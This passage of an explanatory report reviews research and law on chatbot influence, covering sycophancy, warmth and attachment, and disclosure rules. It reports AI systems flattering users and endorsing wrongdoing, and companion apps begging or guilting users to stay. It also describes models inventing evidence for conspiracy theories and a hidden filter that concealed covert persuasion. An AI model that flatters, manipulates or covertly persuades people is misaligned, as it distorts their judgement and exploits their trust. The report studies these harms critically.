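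A more ambitious safeguard would check the conclusion as well as the individual claims. GPT-5.2 seems to do something like this. When it was asked to promote conspiracy theories and explicitly allowed to invent evidence, it complied in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each complied in at least 88%. So refusal training can stop some harmful persuasion if the question has a right answer. Questions about basic income or housing policy don't have one, and a model that refused to argue for one side would be useless to a student preparing for a debate on them.

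Operators can also use filters for their own purposes. In the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each mention of basic income sounded natural. If a mention in a reply's closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. The filter worked as intended and made the hidden persuasion harder to notice.

Limiting how much and how fast a chatbot writes would not require anyone to judge its arguments. In the experiment with coached debaters, those limits cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or nearly a third, but it was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The limits would also apply when a user wanted a long tenancy agreement explained.

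## How do flattery, human-like manner and memory create trust and dependence?

Few people in the eight-week experiment brought up basic income, but users often talk about their own lives. A man who describes a quarrel with his sister usually wants to know whether he was right, and a chatbot trained to please him will tend to say he was. Its warm manner, memory of earlier chats and constant availability may also lead him to return. Experiments show that flattery increases trust and a warm manner increases attachment, but they have found surprisingly little effect from memory.

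### Why training rewards agreement

In post-training, the rewards for well-liked answers often come from a preference model, a separate model trained on people's ratings to predict what they will like. If raters like being told they are right, the preference model gives agreement a high score, and the chatbot becomes sycophantic without anyone intending it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of the posts. When given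 statements about harmful or dishonest conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

Much of this flattery is mild. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home if a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Reddit votes aren't a moral authority, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid raters as the standard.

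### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial products do.

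People who discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%), and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where feeling in the right rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to repair fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One likely reason is that the flattering replies contained much less about how the other person might see things.

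Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more. They rated it 6 to 9% higher on competence and integrity and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with a similar question. Many described it as objective or fair, and the effects were stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective. This makes flattery from a chatbot more troublesome than flattery from a friend, because most people know that a friend is on their side.

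These experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them too confident. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to an intention to return after one conversation, not an inability to stop.

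### Why users reward the answers that serve them badly

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Training on such ratings will produce more flattery, and a company that trains its model to flatter less risks lower ratings than its competitors.

The same problem appears in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they might regret. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-up than average.

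Ratings were also above average where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where the user had acted against their own values by following Claude's advice or using its wording, and these transcripts often showed signs of regret. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them. User ratings can therefore reveal harms that users notice and report, but they make a conversation look successful when the user is content with a false belief.

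Training on approval doesn't necessarily make harmful replies more common. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and let a preference model choose among them. Although this model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing from more replies neither raised nor lowered the share of harmful ones by much.

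### Does a human-like manner matter?

A friendly tone seems to add nothing to the effect of flattery on judgement. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, machine-like one, and participants felt equally in the right after reading either kind. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine would do little for the man who quarrelled with his sister if it still told him he was right. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in the reply but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. This finding matters for the disclosure duties in the next section.

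Manner does affect attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth much more precisely than a written instruction could. They found a direction in the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

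h′ = h + λv

h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction, and λ is the dose. At λ = +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have its own experiences and took a strong interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot that varied in warmth. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal and emotional subjects and others about politics. On 100-point scales, participants rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The warmer versions' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

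Attachment grew over the same period. Averaged over the month, people who used the warm versions were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Yet they felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less.

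The comparison is only limited evidence of dependence, because sadness rose in every group, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People can be sad about the end of a pleasant routine without depending on it.

Attachment peaked at a moderate dose (λ = +0.5) and was lower at +1, where the chatbot's emotional displays seem to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 existing models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral. A ban on only the most extravagant declarations of love would miss the moderate manner that creates the most attachment.

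The researchers looked for people who came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. This "dependency" pattern appeared in 23% of participants. Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and about one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The term "dependency" overstates the evidence, because the pattern is based only on the direction of two sets of ratings, not on harm to a person's life.

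Perhaps unexpectedly, people who spoke with a human-like chatbot voice in one trial were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some spoke to an expressive, emotionally engaging one. On a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5, scores were 0.07 lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 lower with the engaging voice.

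But those comparisons adjust for how long people talked, and the voice changed how long they talked. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. If an attractive voice creates dependence by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes part of that effect. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users. The trial therefore doesn't establish that an expressive voice is safe.

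### Is memory what binds people?

Memory probably matters a great deal, because it makes separate sessions feel like one relationship. Eom and colleagues note that companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid sell better memory as a premium feature, and they argue that these apps are really selling continuity.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving some chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations and withholding it from others. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. But memory barely changed how much they liked the chatbot and did not change their emotional or social health. It moved participants' view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, while a warm manner moved it by 14. A warm manner made even chatbots without memory seem more personalised.

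This result weakens the case for limiting memory to prevent attachment, as some proposals for children would. But it comes from adults over four weeks, and two years of shared history may have a different effect. Memory could also help maintain an attachment that something else created. Many of the most attached users Sharma and colleagues found became attached first and then kept their own "memory files", with names, anniversaries and shared history, so that the same character could continue in each new chat.

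Continuity matters most to users when a company changes or retires the chatbot they rely on. Eom and colleagues describe users' grief and distress after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. In both cases, people who had built part of their lives around the product felt that they had lost someone.

### Easy to return to, hard to leave

A chatbot's constant availability makes it easy to confide in. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, found that people tended to express dependence after confiding a problem and receiving support. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI because it felt as if there was nobody else. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues varied when people could use the chatbot, so it is still unclear how much availability alone contributes.

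The evidence is much better on what happens when people try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six companion apps. A language model played the user, chatted for four turns and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth, a mental wellbeing app called Flourish, used such a tactic, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

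The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 US adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant said goodbye and received one of the replies below. They were free to stop at once.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time they stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| The chatbot needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
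| The user is leaving without giving an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity kept people talking when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger made them send extra messages in response to all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Guilt had no measurable effect, but participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year might well feel guilty when it says it will be miserable alone.

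The most effective tactic was also the one people minded least, so complaints would be a poor guide to which tactics work. Only 4% of people who replied when the chatbot hinted at one more thing reacted negatively, compared with 33% when it described grabbing their arm.

A minute or two is little time to lose in one evening, and the experiment didn't test whether such replies create dependence over months. The audit also doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the replies deliberately. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might beg a user to stay without being instructed to. But most of the companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to leave such behaviour in place. In a last experiment, however, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, effects that session length alone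 doesn't capture. These effects were especially strong when the chatbot was needy or coercive.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants largely decided how long to talk, with daily averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes, so the trial can't show that longer use caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would probably have been lonelier and talked longer, whatever the chatbot did. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start of the month, but this can't account for events during the month.

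Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but this is weak evidence that the chatbots helped. Every participant used one, so the change could have come from the season or a holiday.

Studies of companion users have the same difficulty. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they might have dropped their friends for the chatbot or turned to it because they had few friends. Following people over time helps a little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But participants chose for themselves whether to have a companion, and almost two-thirds of the original group dropped out. The study corrected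 for the dropouts statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

Evidence from random assignment is less worrying, at least over a month. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots made no difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05. They also found no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

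The subject of conversation mattered a little more. After a month, people who discussed their feelings with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had only one conversation, and the people who discussed politics had improved compared with that group. So the emotional conversations probably did no direct harm, but they took up time that could have gone to something more useful.

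A smaller trial also counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

In short trials, a warm chatbot makes the average adult more attached but not lonelier. Those trials can't rule out harm to a small minority, or harm that takes a year to develop. They also paid people to take part each day, which is a poor model of someone choosing to use a chatbot instead of seeing friends. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper to the MIT and OpenAI trial, gives the payment as $100.

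### How common is dependence in ordinary use?

To estimate how often everyday conversations carry risks for users, Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because the AI agreed that the government was following them. Severe risks of distorting users' moral judgements or actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

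Claude distorted reality most often through flattery, and much less often by making things up. Typically the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user then made further claims based on it. The researchers also found people who depended on Claude to get through the day, asking, for instance, whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of those with moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no working human support. The transcripts don't show whether those people lost their friends before or after they came to rely on Claude.

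These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that pose a severe risk to the user's grasp of reality. The rates measure risk, but the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one in only 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably an underestimate, because they could see only one conversation at a time and users don't always report what happened afterward. The classifiers also make mistakes, and other chatbots may have different rates. Moderate and severe risks became more common in the sample of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, which may reflect changes in Claude, in who uses it or in who rates it.

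People who worry about their chatbot use describe it as a problem of self-control. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The most common theme was difficulty controlling one's own use, which covered compulsion, relapse and attempts to cut down. A forum about addiction attracts people who feel addicted, so these findings describe what dependence is like but don't show how common it is.

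### Should attachment be presumed harmful?

Many users say that chatbots have made their lives better. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google's Jigsaw unit, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most felt more capable because of AI. One American business owner credited a chatbot with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Ten hours before a meeting with investors, the same chatbot failed to deliver a presentation it had promised her. She was furious but kept using it.

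Her reaction suggests that people can rely heavily on a chatbot without trusting it to be accurate. Another participant, a medical student, said he had never trusted it. Better calibrated trust might do little to reduce that kind of reliance. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains and were the most likely to use chatbots for emotional purposes, so a restriction meant to protect them could also take away something they value. But these were perceived gains, and several of the same people worried about losing mental sharpness or becoming dependent.

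A person can benefit from a chatbot and also depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents" among users of companion chatbots. They were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. Whether such a person needs help depends on what the chatbot has replaced. A widower who talks to one every evening loses much more if he has stopped answering his daughter's calls than if he has only given up watching television.

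Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object to how institutions treat users who are attached to chatbots. They start from the principle that adults are competent to interpret their own experience, so anyone who wants to overrule them needs good grounds. They argue that warnings, product designs and some recent laws reverse this by treating a relationship with a chatbot as a sign of confusion, and anything the user says in its defence as further evidence of that confusion. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which affected an estimated 800,000 people, many users said they knew what it was and missed it anyway. Commentators took their complaints as proof of dangerous dependency.

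Bye and Kuhlmann think warnings about chatbots do the most harm to neurodivergent and isolated people, who may have no human friend to talk to instead. An obvious objection is that regulators always have to act under uncertainty, and that product warnings are normal. They answer that these warnings, unlike ordinary ones about a product, tell people they have misunderstood their own feelings.

They are right that attachment doesn't prove delusion, and Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count attachment or deference as harmful in itself. But dependence doesn't require confusion. A smoker can know what a cigarette is and still find it hard to stop. The product can also affect a user's understanding of it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points out of 100.

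Respecting users' own judgement is also a reason to object to some designs. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies that simulate emotion for profit can exploit people. In the farewell experiment, about three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply told the chatbot again that they wanted to leave.

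## Does telling users that they are talking to a machine protect them?

The most common legal protection for chatbot users is a disclosure duty, which requires companies to give them certain information, usually that they are talking to a machine. The EU and twelve US states now have one. These notices inform people, but experiments so far give little reason to think they weaken a chatbot's influence. Many of the people who missed GPT-4o said they had always known it was a machine. The notices are more useful against impersonation.

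### The EU rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that it informs people who interact with it directly that it is an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A shop that simply puts another company's chatbot on its website has no duty under Article 50(1).

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force a few days earlier, did not delay it, though it did delay several key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the article's only grace period, until 2 December 2026, was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems already on the market.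 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the disclosure duty. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Under the guidelines, the notice must appear by the first interaction, where the user will see it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary for vulnerable users, for advice on money, law or health, and for products that people may become attached to, such as AI companions. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

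A provider does not have to tell users that they are talking to a machine if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. The European Commission interprets "obvious" narrowly, to mean that there is almost no doubt. It also says that a provider cannot rely on the obviousness exception if its users include children, older people or others for whom this is less obvious. A general-purpose chatbot would therefore normally need a notice, even though nearly everyone who opens one knows that it is a machine.

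The exception covers coding assistants sold only to professional developers and diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. This fits poorly with the rule's purpose, which is partly to prevent over-reliance, because a doctor who knows that a tool is software may still accept its wrong suggestion.

### The twelve state laws

In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe twelve American state laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Later sections cover the crisis protocols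 and the rules for minors.

The number of laws may well grow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in state legislatures this year. California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah also have chatbot laws that are not specific to companions, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

The twelve laws cover different products. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska include any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Most of the others apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that definitions based on what a system can do, like California's and Washington's, may also cover general-purpose assistants and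 tutors. Oregon's narrower definition covers only chatbots whose design simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

The disclosure rules vary just as much. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while it continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires three-hour reminders only for users the company knows are minors, though it is often described as having the same rule as New York. Adults in California get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. An earlier version of the bill,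 described in an analysis for the California Legislature, did not limit the three-hour reminders to minors.

Washington State's original bill required a notice only where users would be misled, but the final law requires one whether or not they would be.

| Law | In force | Opening notice for adults | Reminders for adults | Reminders for known minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Yes, unless obvious | Likely needed in riskier settings, under the guidelines | Likely needed, in child-friendly form |
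| New York | November 2025 | Yes, at most once a day | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California | January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | None | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would think it human | None | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Washington | January 2027 | Yes | Every three hours | Every hour |

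California's three-hour reminder would hardly ever have reached even the heaviest users in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, who tended to finish the trial more emotionally dependent. A timer that runs within one session is badly suited to an attachment that grows over many short ones, and China's two-hour interval has the same weakness. It is also unclear when California's timer restarts because, as Gluck points out, the law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction or specify how long a pause would end it.

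### Claiming to be human

A notice that users are talking to a machine is of little use if the chatbot then claims to be human. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) therefore requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from making that claim, including when a user asks. According to Tobey and colleagues, several other states require this only for minors. New York will join them in January 2027 under a law that bars chatbots designed to pretend to children that they are human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

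This part of disclosure law regulates what a chatbot says. An inspector can test compliance by opening an account, asking "Are you a real person?" and reading the answer, and a company can train its model not to give the false reply or use a filter to catch it. The main difficulty is fiction, because a user writing a detective story with a companion chatbot may want it to play a human detective, and the Washington law has no exception for role-play. A court would probably have to read one into the word "reasonable".

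The same law covers any other output that conflicts with the notice. A companion chatbot that described its childhood in Ohio would presumably break this rule, but one that said "I missed you" probably would not, because a machine can say that without implying that it is human. The rule therefore places few limits on simulated affection when the user is an adult.

### Borrowed authority

A chatbot can also mislead people who know it is a machine if it claims to be a professional, such as a therapist. A licensed therapist has completed the required training, answers to a regulator and can lose the right to practise. A chatbot that calls itself a therapist benefits from the trust these controls have earned, but none of them applies to it. Labelling the chatbot as an AI doesn't correct the impression, because a user could easily believe that some authority had approved an AI therapist.

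Tobey and colleagues report that several of the companion laws forbid a company to program or permit its chatbot to claim that it is a mental health professional or can provide licensed care. Because many companion apps let users design their own characters, a company could break such a rule by hosting a character that a user had presented as a psychologist. At least eight other state laws, in Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont, place similar restrictions on chatbots designed or promoted for mental health. Colorado's companion law also covers other licensed professions, including healthcare providers, dietitians and attorneys.

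These bans are narrow, easy to justify and fairly easy to enforce, since a false claim to a licence is usually visible in a single message. But they mostly cover what a chatbot claims to be, not how it behaves. A companion chatbot could spend an hour interpreting someone's childhood without mentioning a qualification. Connecticut has gone further for minors, with a rule based on what the product can do. It forbids a company to offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of "offering mental health services", with tightly defined exceptions.

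### Do labels weaken persuasion?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 test of authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an argument written by GPT-4o for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

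Most people who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not measurably reduce how much the arguments persuaded them. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, whereas 31% of those without a label thought that an AI had written the argument. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.1 points, give or take about 1.8, compared with no label. The study could have missed a small effect, but the label is unlikely to have reduced the increase in support by much more than 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

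Comparing the AI label with the human expert label gives slightly more encouraging results. Arguments with the AI label were 1.0 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who believed the label, they were 1.8 points less persuasive, which is borderline statistically significant. The gap was wider among older participants. For most laws, however, the relevant comparison is with no label, because human authors do not have to label their work.

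This result may not apply directly to chatbots, because participants read one message and could not reply. The label also described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than any notice the law requires. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have failed because the arguments relied on facts and evidence, which seem credible from any source, and that a label might matter more for a personal, human-sounding appeal. If they are right, a notice could weaken the effect of a companion chatbot's expressions of affection more than the effect of an argument about tax.

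Earlier research was mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from an AI. In a third, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice no lower and were just as willing to use it. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate a labelled message as less convincing and still change their minds after reading it. Similarly, in the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label lowered people's trust but not the effect on their judgement.

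A label that identifies a chatbot as AI could increase users' trust. Gallegos and colleagues considered this possibility because some people associate AI with expertise, but their results did not support it. The risk may be greater in personal matters, because someone who thinks machines are neutral could see the label as a reason to trust the advice.

### Reminders and attachment

Supporters of repeated reminders have a good answer to the objection that users already know they are talking to a machine. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), accepts that people know this but says they start to treat the AI as human anyway. On this view, a reminder interrupts a growing attachment, much as a clock in a casino may prompt some gamblers to go home even if the time doesn't surprise them.

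Bores's claim is plausible, but the evidence so far neither supports nor refutes it. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by MIT and OpenAI show that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is a machine, but neither trial varied whether participants got reminders. In a simple test, researchers could randomly assign users of the same companion to see a reminder every 20 minutes, once a day or not at all, then after several months compare how dependent they are and how much time they spend with other people.

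Such an experiment should also look for harm. Some users turn to a companion chatbot because they have nobody else, and a message saying that it isn't a person may remind them that they are alone. California's notice for minors also includes a suggestion to take a break, which is good advice after three hours of role-play but possibly dangerous if the teenager has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. The law requires a referral to a crisis service in that case, but a product that runs its timer separately from its crisis detection could show both messages within a minute. Bye and Kuhlmann's objection to warnings is strongest against these repeated notices, because a user who has already said she knows what the chatbot is may reasonably feel disbelieved when she is told again every three hours.

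Most users will probably stop paying attention to notices that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit notices to the setting and avoid needless interruptions. It also suggests permanent labels, icons and, for voice products, spoken statements. Cardiff University's *Philosophical Foundations for Chatbot Regulation* (2024) proposes giving the AI a clearly non-human voice instead of an opening notice. A voice is harder to ignore than a banner because it is part of every reply. The experiments on warmth also suggest that a less human manner reduces attachment, an effect nobody has yet shown for notices. But a rule about voices would regulate the product's design and remove something many users like.

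### What a useful warning would say

Users learn from the standard notice that they are talking to a machine, but not whose interests it serves. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, an ordinary AI notice would have been accurate but would have left out the fact participants needed, that the assistant had secret instructions to argue against them.

Warning people about persuasion seems to work better than labeling who wrote a message. The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion much more than the authorship labels that Gallegos and colleagues tested, but the comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways. The difference in results fits the idea that people can use a warning about a message's purpose more easily than a fact about its author. A warning still doesn't fully protect people, since the chatbots in the election experiments changed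 attitudes even among people who knew the chatbots' purpose.

Warnings can also make people reject good advice, much as suspicion of political bias made people resist ChatGPT's corrections about economics. General disclaimers in medicine or law carry the same risk. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 medical questions correctly and its user accepts every answer. A permanent notice that the chatbot makes mistakes might lead her to disregard one answer in five. Because the notice doesn't identify the wrong answers, she would on average disregard two of the ten wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones.

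Now suppose that the chatbot marks 20 particular answers as uncertain, and that eight of the ten wrong ones are among them. If she checks only those 20 with a pharmacist, she catches eight errors and checks just 12 answers that were right. Stated uncertainty is much more useful than a blanket disclaimer, but only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A model that confidently tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room would not flag that answer. In the UK medical experiment, a blanket line such as "I am not a doctor" would not have helped people choose among the conditions that their chatbot suggested, but a ranking of those conditions, with the reason that one of them needed an ambulance, might have helped.

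In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) propose regular reminders that a chatbot is not a therapist, a person or a friend, and that it makes errors. They combine these with limits on time, memory and simulated empathy, but call the whole package a partial solution because users may find workarounds or move to products without such safeguards. They want developers to bear most of the responsibility. A disclaimer leaves that responsibility with users, who have to work out what to do differently.

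### What a notice can still do

Notices help most when people would otherwise mistake a machine for a human. Without a label, 39% of participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues thought a human had written GPT-4o's argument. This kind of mistake matters more in a conversation, where someone might tell a supposed human adviser at their bank things they would not type into a chatbot, or feel obliged to be polite to a caller that is software.

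The EU rule suits this problem well, particularly for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will contact people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. Determined fraudsters will ignore the rule, but those using an ordinary commercial product would first have to get around the disclosure its provider built in. Most of the state companion laws do much less to address this problem, since they generally exclude customer service and other business uses, where people are more likely to be unsure whether they are talking to a person.

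Disclosure duties are also easy to enforce, because one screenshot can prove that a notice is missing. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Washington treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under its consumer protection law, and California lets injured users sue. A chatbot's false claim to be human or to hold a licence could also be useful evidence in a wider deception case.

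The risk is that companies will use the notice as a defence. Lawmakers have partly anticipated this. California's companion law does not relieve companies of their obligations under other laws, and the European Commission says that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful in other respects. A company can still argue that a customer who saw the notice every day was not deceived, and it would usually be right on the narrow question of whether she thought she was talking to a person.

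## When does the law treat a chatbot's influence as manipulation?

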